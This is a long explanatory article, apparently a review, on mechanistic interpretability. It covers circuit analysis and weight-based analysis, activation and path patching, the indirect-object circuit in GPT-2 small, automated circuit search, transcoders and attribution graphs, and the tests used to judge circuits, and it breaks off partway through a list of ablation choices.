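# Interpreting Neural Networks through Circuits and through Weight Structure

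## What are circuit analysis and weight-based analysis, and what does each look at?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training nudges these constants, example after example, towards values that give better answers, and nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows. Anyone who has the parameter file can inspect every number in it and compute the network's answer to any input, but the file does not explain the method behind the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

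Circuit analysis isolates the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour by running the network on chosen inputs and changing some of the values it computes internally. Weight-based analysis looks for structure in the network's parameters, mostly or entirely without running it.

### Weights, biases and activations

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias. In many networks, the total then passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the neuron's activation on that input.

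A neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, can compute a logical AND. If both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). When both inputs are 1, the activation is 1. Otherwise the total before ReLU is 0 or −1, so the activation is 0. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) start from this formula in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* and find that small trained networks use a softer form of it, with a learned number in place of the exact 1.

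Weights and biases stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input. Because of the ReLU, many activations are exactly zero on any given input, and a neuron with a zero activation passes nothing on, whatever its outgoing weights are.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them.

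Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but any later layer can read what an earlier layer has added. If we ignore a rescaling step that most models include, layers read from and write to the stream by multiplying by a matrix. Multiplying an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights therefore gives the effective connection between them, called a virtual weight.

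Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads that work side by side, and two matrices determine what a head does. The QK matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, sets where the head looks. For a current token with vector xᵢ and a token at or before it with vector xⱼ, it yields a score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ

A function named softmax turns the scores for all available tokens into positive fractions A(i, j) that add up to 1. The OV matrix, the product of the head's output and value weights, sets what the head copies from the places where it looks. The head adds this sum to the current token's vector:

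Σⱼ A(i, j) · OV · xⱼ

The split between the two matrices causes errors that can be found in the weights. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with only a single attention layer between embedding and output, and multiplied the matrices together so that each product mapped tokens to tokens. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and its output from "keep" makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head then correctly promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV matrix acts on "keep" the same way whatever the current token is, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors were common in their models.

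The other layers are multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately and consists of neurons like the AND neuron above, though many models use a smoother function than ReLU. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The shortest path through the model goes directly from embedding to unembedding, and the weights along it often store common pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

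### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image. It often corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. In the simplest case, that direction lies along a single neuron's axis. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each fires for a curve in one orientation and gradually stops firing as the curve rotates away from it.

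The same classifier contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a weight between two neurons that each have five meanings corresponds to 25 possible connections between meanings.

One cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues found it when they traced a neuron that responded specifically to cars into the next layer, where the car feature was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) later produced superposition deliberately by training small networks to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. With five features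 and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when every feature was present most of the time. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored additional ones at angles to each other.

A two-dimensional example shows why features need to be rare. Suppose five features are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, and one of them is present with strength 1. A reading along either neighbouring arrow gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the two farther arrows gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. These false readings are called interference. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes them all and leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present. Now suppose two features are present, with one absent feature between them. The absent feature reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, while each of the two present features reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12,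 which the ReLU turns into zero. The output then contains the wrong feature and neither of the right ones, so the arrangement works only if such coincidences are uncommon.

However, lack of room doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons. Adler and colleagues trained a network with sixteen hidden neurons on a formula made of eight ANDs. That was enough for each AND to have its own neuron, but one neuron still responded to four of the eight.

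A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour. For example, Olah and colleagues traced how crude early curve detectors in InceptionV1 feed into the full curve detectors. The weights between detectors of the same orientation are positive along the curve, and the weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative.

Researchers mostly test such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and seeing what changes. They may set the part's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, is related to the last option. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the current input and 2 on average, and feeds a logit through a weight of 0.5. Setting the activation to zero lowers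 the logit by 1.5, but setting it to its average lowers the logit by only 0.5, so the neuron's apparent importance depends partly on the replacement value.

### Three questions for any method

"Circuit analysis" and "weight-based analysis" each refer to a mix of methods. The methods differ in what unit they analyze, whether they need data, and whether their claims cover one input, one task or all inputs.

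The unit of analysis may be a head, a neuron, a feature, a single weight or a piece of a weight matrix. Heads and neurons are the obvious choices because they are already part of the architecture, but they do not always match individual, interpretable computations, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Many researchers therefore train new units. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP layers with a form of transcoder, a wider and sparsely active layer trained to reproduce their outputs, and then maps how the active units influence each other and the model's output in an attribution graph. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such a replacement has a different functional form from the original layers, which makes it hard to relate the resulting explanation to the parameters the model actually uses.

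The two approaches can differ sharply in how much data they need. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, factors the model's weight matrices into singular vectors and interprets these without any dataset. It criticises activation-based methods for needing large image collections to gather activations for every component under study.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these graphs describe why a model behaves as it does on a specific example, and that analyzing the model as a whole remains a further goal. A circuit in the more usual sense covers a task, such as completing one type of sentence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation for each weight in a model whose training forced most weights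 to zero. Adler and colleagues, who set the strictest standard of these, hold that circuits built from transcoders show which features influence which on a specific input, but not how the features depend on each other across all inputs or what function connects them.

| Method | Unit | Use of data | Reach of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph, as in *Circuit Tracing* | unit of a transcoder | to train the transcoder, then one prompt | one input |
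| Circuit for a task | head, neuron or feature | a set of prompts for the task | one task |
| Sign patterns in small networks, as in Adler and colleagues | feature channel code (a group of neurons that serves one feature) | none after training | all inputs |
| Singular vectors, as in *From Weights to Concepts* | singular vector of a weight matrix | none after training | all inputs |
| Parameter decomposition, as in Bushnaq and colleagues | parameter subcomponent (a simple matrix, one of many that add up to a weight matrix) | to find the pieces and to test them | all inputs, as far as the data represent them |

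The two approaches overlap. The 2021 study by Elhage and colleagues is considered a founding work on transformer circuits, but much of it analyzes weights. They used the matrices of a model with two attention layers to calculate how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. The calculation pointed to a few heads, now known as induction heads, that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They then tested the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics couldn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also used an ablation to confirm that a class of interactions between heads, which they had set aside, mattered little.

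Recent weight-based work has instead moved toward using data. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a small language model into parameter subcomponents, which they select by ablation on data. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, defines a subcomponent as important on an input if the model needs it to compute its output there, and unimportant to the extent that it can be ablated without changing that output. This work studies weights, but its evidence comes from running the model, so *From Weights to Concepts* classifies it as data-dependent.

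### Two neurons, one of them idle

A very small network shows what each kind of evidence can miss. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons, A and B, whose activations it adds up:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

Neuron A computes the AND of x₁ and x₂, and neuron B computes the AND of x₃ and x₄. Suppose a researcher studies the network on data in which x₄ is always 0, perhaps because x₄ marks a word that never appears in the chosen prompts. The other three variables vary freely, so there are eight possible inputs in the data. The table shows three of them, followed by two inputs that are not in the data.

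| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | In the data? | A | B | y | y with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On the data, B computes ReLU(x₃ − 1), which is 0 whether x₃ is 0 or 1. Ablating B therefore changes nothing, whether the researcher replaces its value with zero, its average or its value on another input in the data, because all of these are 0. Ablating A lowers y from 1 to 0 on two of the eight inputs. The researcher concludes that A alone is the circuit, and A alone does reproduce the full network's output on all eight. The conclusion is correct for this data, but it fails for the network on four of the sixteen possible inputs, where x₃ and x₄ are both 1.

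More data of the same type would not reveal the mistake. Making weights the unit of analysis doesn't help much either if the test is still ablation on data, because, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, a ReLU neuron that does not fire has no effect on anything downstream. Their method does require the pieces to add up to the original weights, so B's weights would at least remain somewhere in the sum. Training on the same eight inputs is unlikely to have produced B, since the gradient that adjusts a ReLU neuron's weights is zero on inputs where the neuron's total is negative. The network probably trained on a wider range of inputs than the researcher chose to study, as is normal for language models.

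A researcher who reads the weights finds B immediately. It has weights of 1 on x₃ and x₄ and a bias of −1, so it computes an AND and would fire if both inputs were on. A's weights have the same form, so the weights alone don't show that A accounts for everything the network does on the data and B for nothing, because that depends on which inputs occur.

This is a small inconvenience with four inputs, but it can mislead badly in a transformer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the virtual weights that run directly from each input token to each possible next token. The largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. They attribute this to superposition: the model passes 4,096 different tokens through vectors of only 256 numbers, and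 some connections arise merely because tokens share that space. Neuron B would be useful if x₄ ever came on, but the connection from "IN" to "utions" has no use, and you can't tell that from its size. To separate useful connections from useless ones, Turner and colleagues had to use data, estimating each connection's effect on the output over some 537 million tokens of text.

Strong weights are still often informative. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the two kinds of evidence on the prompt "The team completed all", and at least one link appears both in the circuit traced from the prompt and among the strong weights. For another feature in the same circuit, the tokens with the strongest weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to when the feature fires. An earlier feature activates it, and the weight between those two features is also extremely strong.

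## How is a circuit found in a trained transformer?

Researchers find most circuits in transformers by activation patching. At first they chose and interpreted every patch by hand. Later they wrote programs to search for circuits, and moved from attention heads and neurons to smaller units trained for the purpose.

### Activation patching

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The procedure takes three runs:

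1. **Clean run.** The model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value stored in the clean run.

If the patch moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. A common measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of a patch is the share of the lost difference that it restores:

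effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is then 6/8 = 0.75. Repeating the patched run for every attention head shows which heads matter for this pair of prompts.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates components that detect the language. Patching misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model can't answer without it.

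Some early experiments used no second prompt and instead added random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped words on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The strongest effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that normal text never produces, and they recommend swapping words.

Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. That shows which components the answer depends on, whereas copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that combines two earlier components, A and B:

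| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value of A into the corrupted run | no effect, because B is still wrong | restores the answer |
| Corrupted value of A into the clean run | breaks the answer | no effect, because B is still right |

The same holds for patches to B, so a researcher who patches in only one direction can miss both components.

### Path patching

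Patching a component changes what every later component reads from it, so a large effect doesn't show which path the effect took to the output. Component A might influence the output only through component B, or A might write to the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases.

Path patching separates the direct effects of a component A from its indirect effects. It changes what one chosen component receives from A and keeps what all the others receive from A the same. If patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect, A is directly connected to the output.

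Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed the technique to find what became the standard example of a transformer circuit.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and a simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

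Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order in which information flows through the model.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
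| Induction heads | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | the last word | the second "John" | which name and which position to avoid |
| Name mover heads | the last word | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | the last word | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | the last word | varies from head to head | a higher logit for "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

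They found the heads in roughly the reverse order, starting at the output. Their corrupted prompts kept the grammar of the originals but used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect and attended mainly to "Mary".

To check that the three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues used the model's weights. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For the three heads, the original name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, had the opposite effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads protect the model from being confidently wrong.

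The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's query determines what it attends to, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out because patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

These S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" but attend to the second, so they must get the position from elsewhere. By patching the paths into their values, Wang and colleagues traced it to the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. They then replaced the output of both groups with output from sentences with different position information. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. The duplicate token and induction heads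 evidently pass on a position in the sentence, which is a different role from the one induction heads were first known for.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

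The circuit doesn't cover the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain only how information about the names moves between positions.

The search also took a lot of manual work. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they patched the output of one head at a time and measured the logit difference. They concluded that finding the full circuit required both path patching and extensive inspection by hand.

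### Attribution patching

Each patch requires a new run of the model, which becomes expensive when the components are small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once. If a is an activation in the clean run, a′ is its value in the corrupted run and L is the metric, such as the logit difference, then:

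L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the metric changes as a moves away from its clean value. The formula is a first-order approximation because it assumes that this rate is constant between a and a′. Two forward passes give every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

Attribution patching's estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between the clean and corrupted activations. For example, if a head divides its attention between two tokens, the softmax gives the first token a share of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. If d is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the share falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at d = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked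 far too low, and they attribute this largely to saturated attention. To correct for this, they recompute the softmax exactly and approximate only what comes after it.

The approximation can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the approximation puts the indirect part at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They then run real activation patching on the top-ranked components.

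Attribution patching also depends on the choice of metric L. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If L is the KL divergence from the clean run's output, it is at its minimum in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero and attribution patching estimates every effect as zero.

### Automated searches

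An automated search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects a node to any later node that takes its output as input. The search removes an edge by giving the later node the earlier node's corrupted output instead of its clean output. The remaining edges form the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues introduced the first widely used search of this type, Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures the change in the model's output, usually by KL divergence. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge permanently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC recovered known circuits without human help, including those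 for IOI and "Greater-Than", a task where the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year.

This search is greedy because it tests one edge at a time and never revisits a decision. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. Removing the first has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. The second is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first edge instead.

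Repeated runs produce different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. They varied how common the tokens in the prompts were and ran each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different edges are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, and Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select.

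ACDC is also slow, because the number of steps grows with the number of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the search with edge attribution patching, which scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This method matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The result surprised them, because the scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patching. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores correlated only weakly with those effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them about twofold. Syed and colleagues recommend running edge attribution patching first and then using ACDC on the remaining edges.

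A later version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values instead of using only the gradient at the clean value. In the two-token example above, averaging enough slopes between d = 6 and d = −2 would recover the full drop of 0.88. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG for all its circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a variant of EAP-IG has the best average score on a recent circuit-discovery benchmark.

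Edge attribution patching scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, presented in 2024, chooses the edges together. It freezes the model's weights and gives the edge from each node j to each later node i a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Node i then receives a blend of clean outputs yⱼ and corrupted outputs ỹⱼ:

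input to node i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once. One part of the training objective keeps the output close to the full model's, and another pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cutoff turns each mask into 0 or 1. Because every node can receive a different blend, the program has to store each component's output separately, which takes more memory than adding them all into one residual stream.

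On IOI sentences with varied wording, Edge Pruning found circuits that had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and were equally faithful to the full model's output. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, whose 3.88 million edges are too many for ACDC. They prompted the model to evaluate logical expressions in two ways, with instructions and with examples. For each, a circuit with 0.04% of the edges matched the full model's performance. The two circuits overlapped substantially, and each also worked well on the other type of prompt.

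### Smaller units: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

None of these searches shows what information an edge carries. An MLP layer is a single node in the graph, yet it takes part in many unrelated tasks, and so do most attention heads. Neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic. Researchers therefore began to train new units, each meant to represent one feature.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations x by way of a much wider set of units f, nearly all of which are zero on any given input:

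f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on active units. Because the penalty keeps few units active on each input, each unit tends to represent a recurring property of the text. Each unit adds its own direction to x̂, so the directions can overlap, as superposition requires. Researchers label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

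A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns them into other features, since that happens inside polysemantic neurons. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with sparse units that predict the layer's output from its input, so a unit affects later units through fixed weights instead of the original neurons.

*Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, uses cross-layer transcoders. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the units' activations aˡ and the predicted output ŷˡ are:

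aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. Training reduces the prediction error summed over all layers, again with a penalty on active units.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose units write to several layers, shorten the chains researchers have to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven steps in which every unit stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed these into units in the first layer. However, if the model does build up its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the shorter path hides this.

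### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million units on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million units on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but without high confidence.

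Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders leaves large errors, so researchers build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators in the model's rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, though it may not compute that output in the same way.

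With these values frozen, the influence of one unit on another is linear. If unit s has activation aₛ and the weights along all the paths from s to a later unit t add up to wₛₜ, the edge between them is:

A(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

If a unit has activation 3 and its total weight to a later unit t is 0.4, it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to t's input. The contributions from all earlier units, tokens and error nodes add up to t's total input before its threshold is applied.

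Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step removes most of them. It first makes all edges positive and rescales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence of every node on every other. Dropping the weakest nodes and edges typically leaves a tenth as many nodes, which together explain 20% less of the behaviour. A person then groups similar units by hand.

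One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph splits into parallel paths. On one, units for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" unit, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths use approximate sizes to arrive at a sum near 92. Together, the paths favour 95. Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar collection of shortcuts by studying plain neurons.

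The "6 + 9" unit is needed because a single threshold unit can't recognise a sum. Suppose a unit adds one contribution from each of the two numbers, and f(x, y) is the total before its threshold, taken as zero for simplicity. Then:

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A detector for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side would be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, so the unit would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Since neither of those sums is 5, the model needs an intermediate step.

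Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by changing units inside the original model. They set the units for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal value, keeping the attention patterns fixed. As expected from the graph, this suppressed the "6 + 9" units and the units for sums ending in 5, while the approximate-size path stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98. When they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the separate paths than for any exact explanation of the new answers.

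A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including planning and refusals. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights.

Researchers can build the same kind of graph from plain MLP neurons instead of transcoders. Neurons belong to the original model and need no extra training, but in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, both types of transcoder did substantially better on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores.

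### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes sometimes make up most of the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active units, but a behavior may depend on a unit being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress "can't answer" units. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed those units.

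Frozen attention is a more basic limitation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt". A graph of the IOI circuit would probably have the same problem. The circuit's S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph with frozen attention would link "Mary" to the answer but omit the part that rules out "John".

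Ameisen and colleagues suggested a way to include attention. If each token's vector is a sum of features, with activations a and directions u, the attention score between two tokens splits into one term for each pair of features:

score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) · a_g(j) · (u_fᵀ · QK · u_g)

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair the feature "this word is Aunt" at the current token with the feature "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". The difficulty is that there are so many terms. If 100 features are active at each token, a single attention score in one head has 10,000 pairs. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to cover attention.

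In 2026, Franco and colleagues found circuits with a method called ACC++. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, ACC++ splits each head's QK matrix into singular vectors and traces the flow of information in a single forward pass, without patching. The circuits it found for individual IOI prompts fell into several families, so part of the variation between circuits for the same task may come from the wording of the prompts.

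## How is a circuit tested, and what can the tests miss?

A search for a circuit always returns a result, and two searches on the same task often return different circuits. Researchers judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the remaining parts do the task. The score depends on how they ablate. Several different circuits can also score well, and a single circuit that scores well can combine two mechanisms.

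### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria that later studies have adapted. In what follows, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and F is the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. For any set of heads K, C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the model with the heads in K ablated.

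Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task as well as the full model. Researchers often report it as a percentage:

faithfulness = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the circuit's original score as 87%. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit's 26 heads produced a logit difference of about 3.1 without the other heads.

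Completeness requires the circuit to contain every part that the model uses for the task. To test it, a researcher ablates the same heads K in the circuit and in the full model. Both should suffer equally:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| ≈ 0 for every K ⊆ C

The backup name movers show why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit without them could still be faithful, because they do little while the three name movers work. But if we remove the three name movers as the set K, the full model keeps about 95% of its logit difference, roughly 3.4, while this circuit has lost the heads that write the answer. Testing every possible K is impractical, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

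Minimality requires every part v of the circuit to matter:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some K ⊆ C

The set K is needed because some heads are redundant. Removing a backup head from the intact circuit changes little, but removing it after the name movers have been removed makes a clear difference. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit failed the hardest tests, though it did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful.

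Researchers usually use simpler measures to test circuits found by automated search. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure the circuit's accuracy, the model's accuracy without the circuit, and the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains. The second measure is close to the completeness test with K = C. If the model can still do the task without the circuit, the circuit is incomplete. The third measures only size, so a low value doesn't prove that every edge is needed.

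In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned similar requirements into statistical tests of preservation, localization and minimality. The same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for inputs on which published circuits produce different outputs from the full model, and found that the indirect-object circuit can fail on quite ordinary inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests.

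### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
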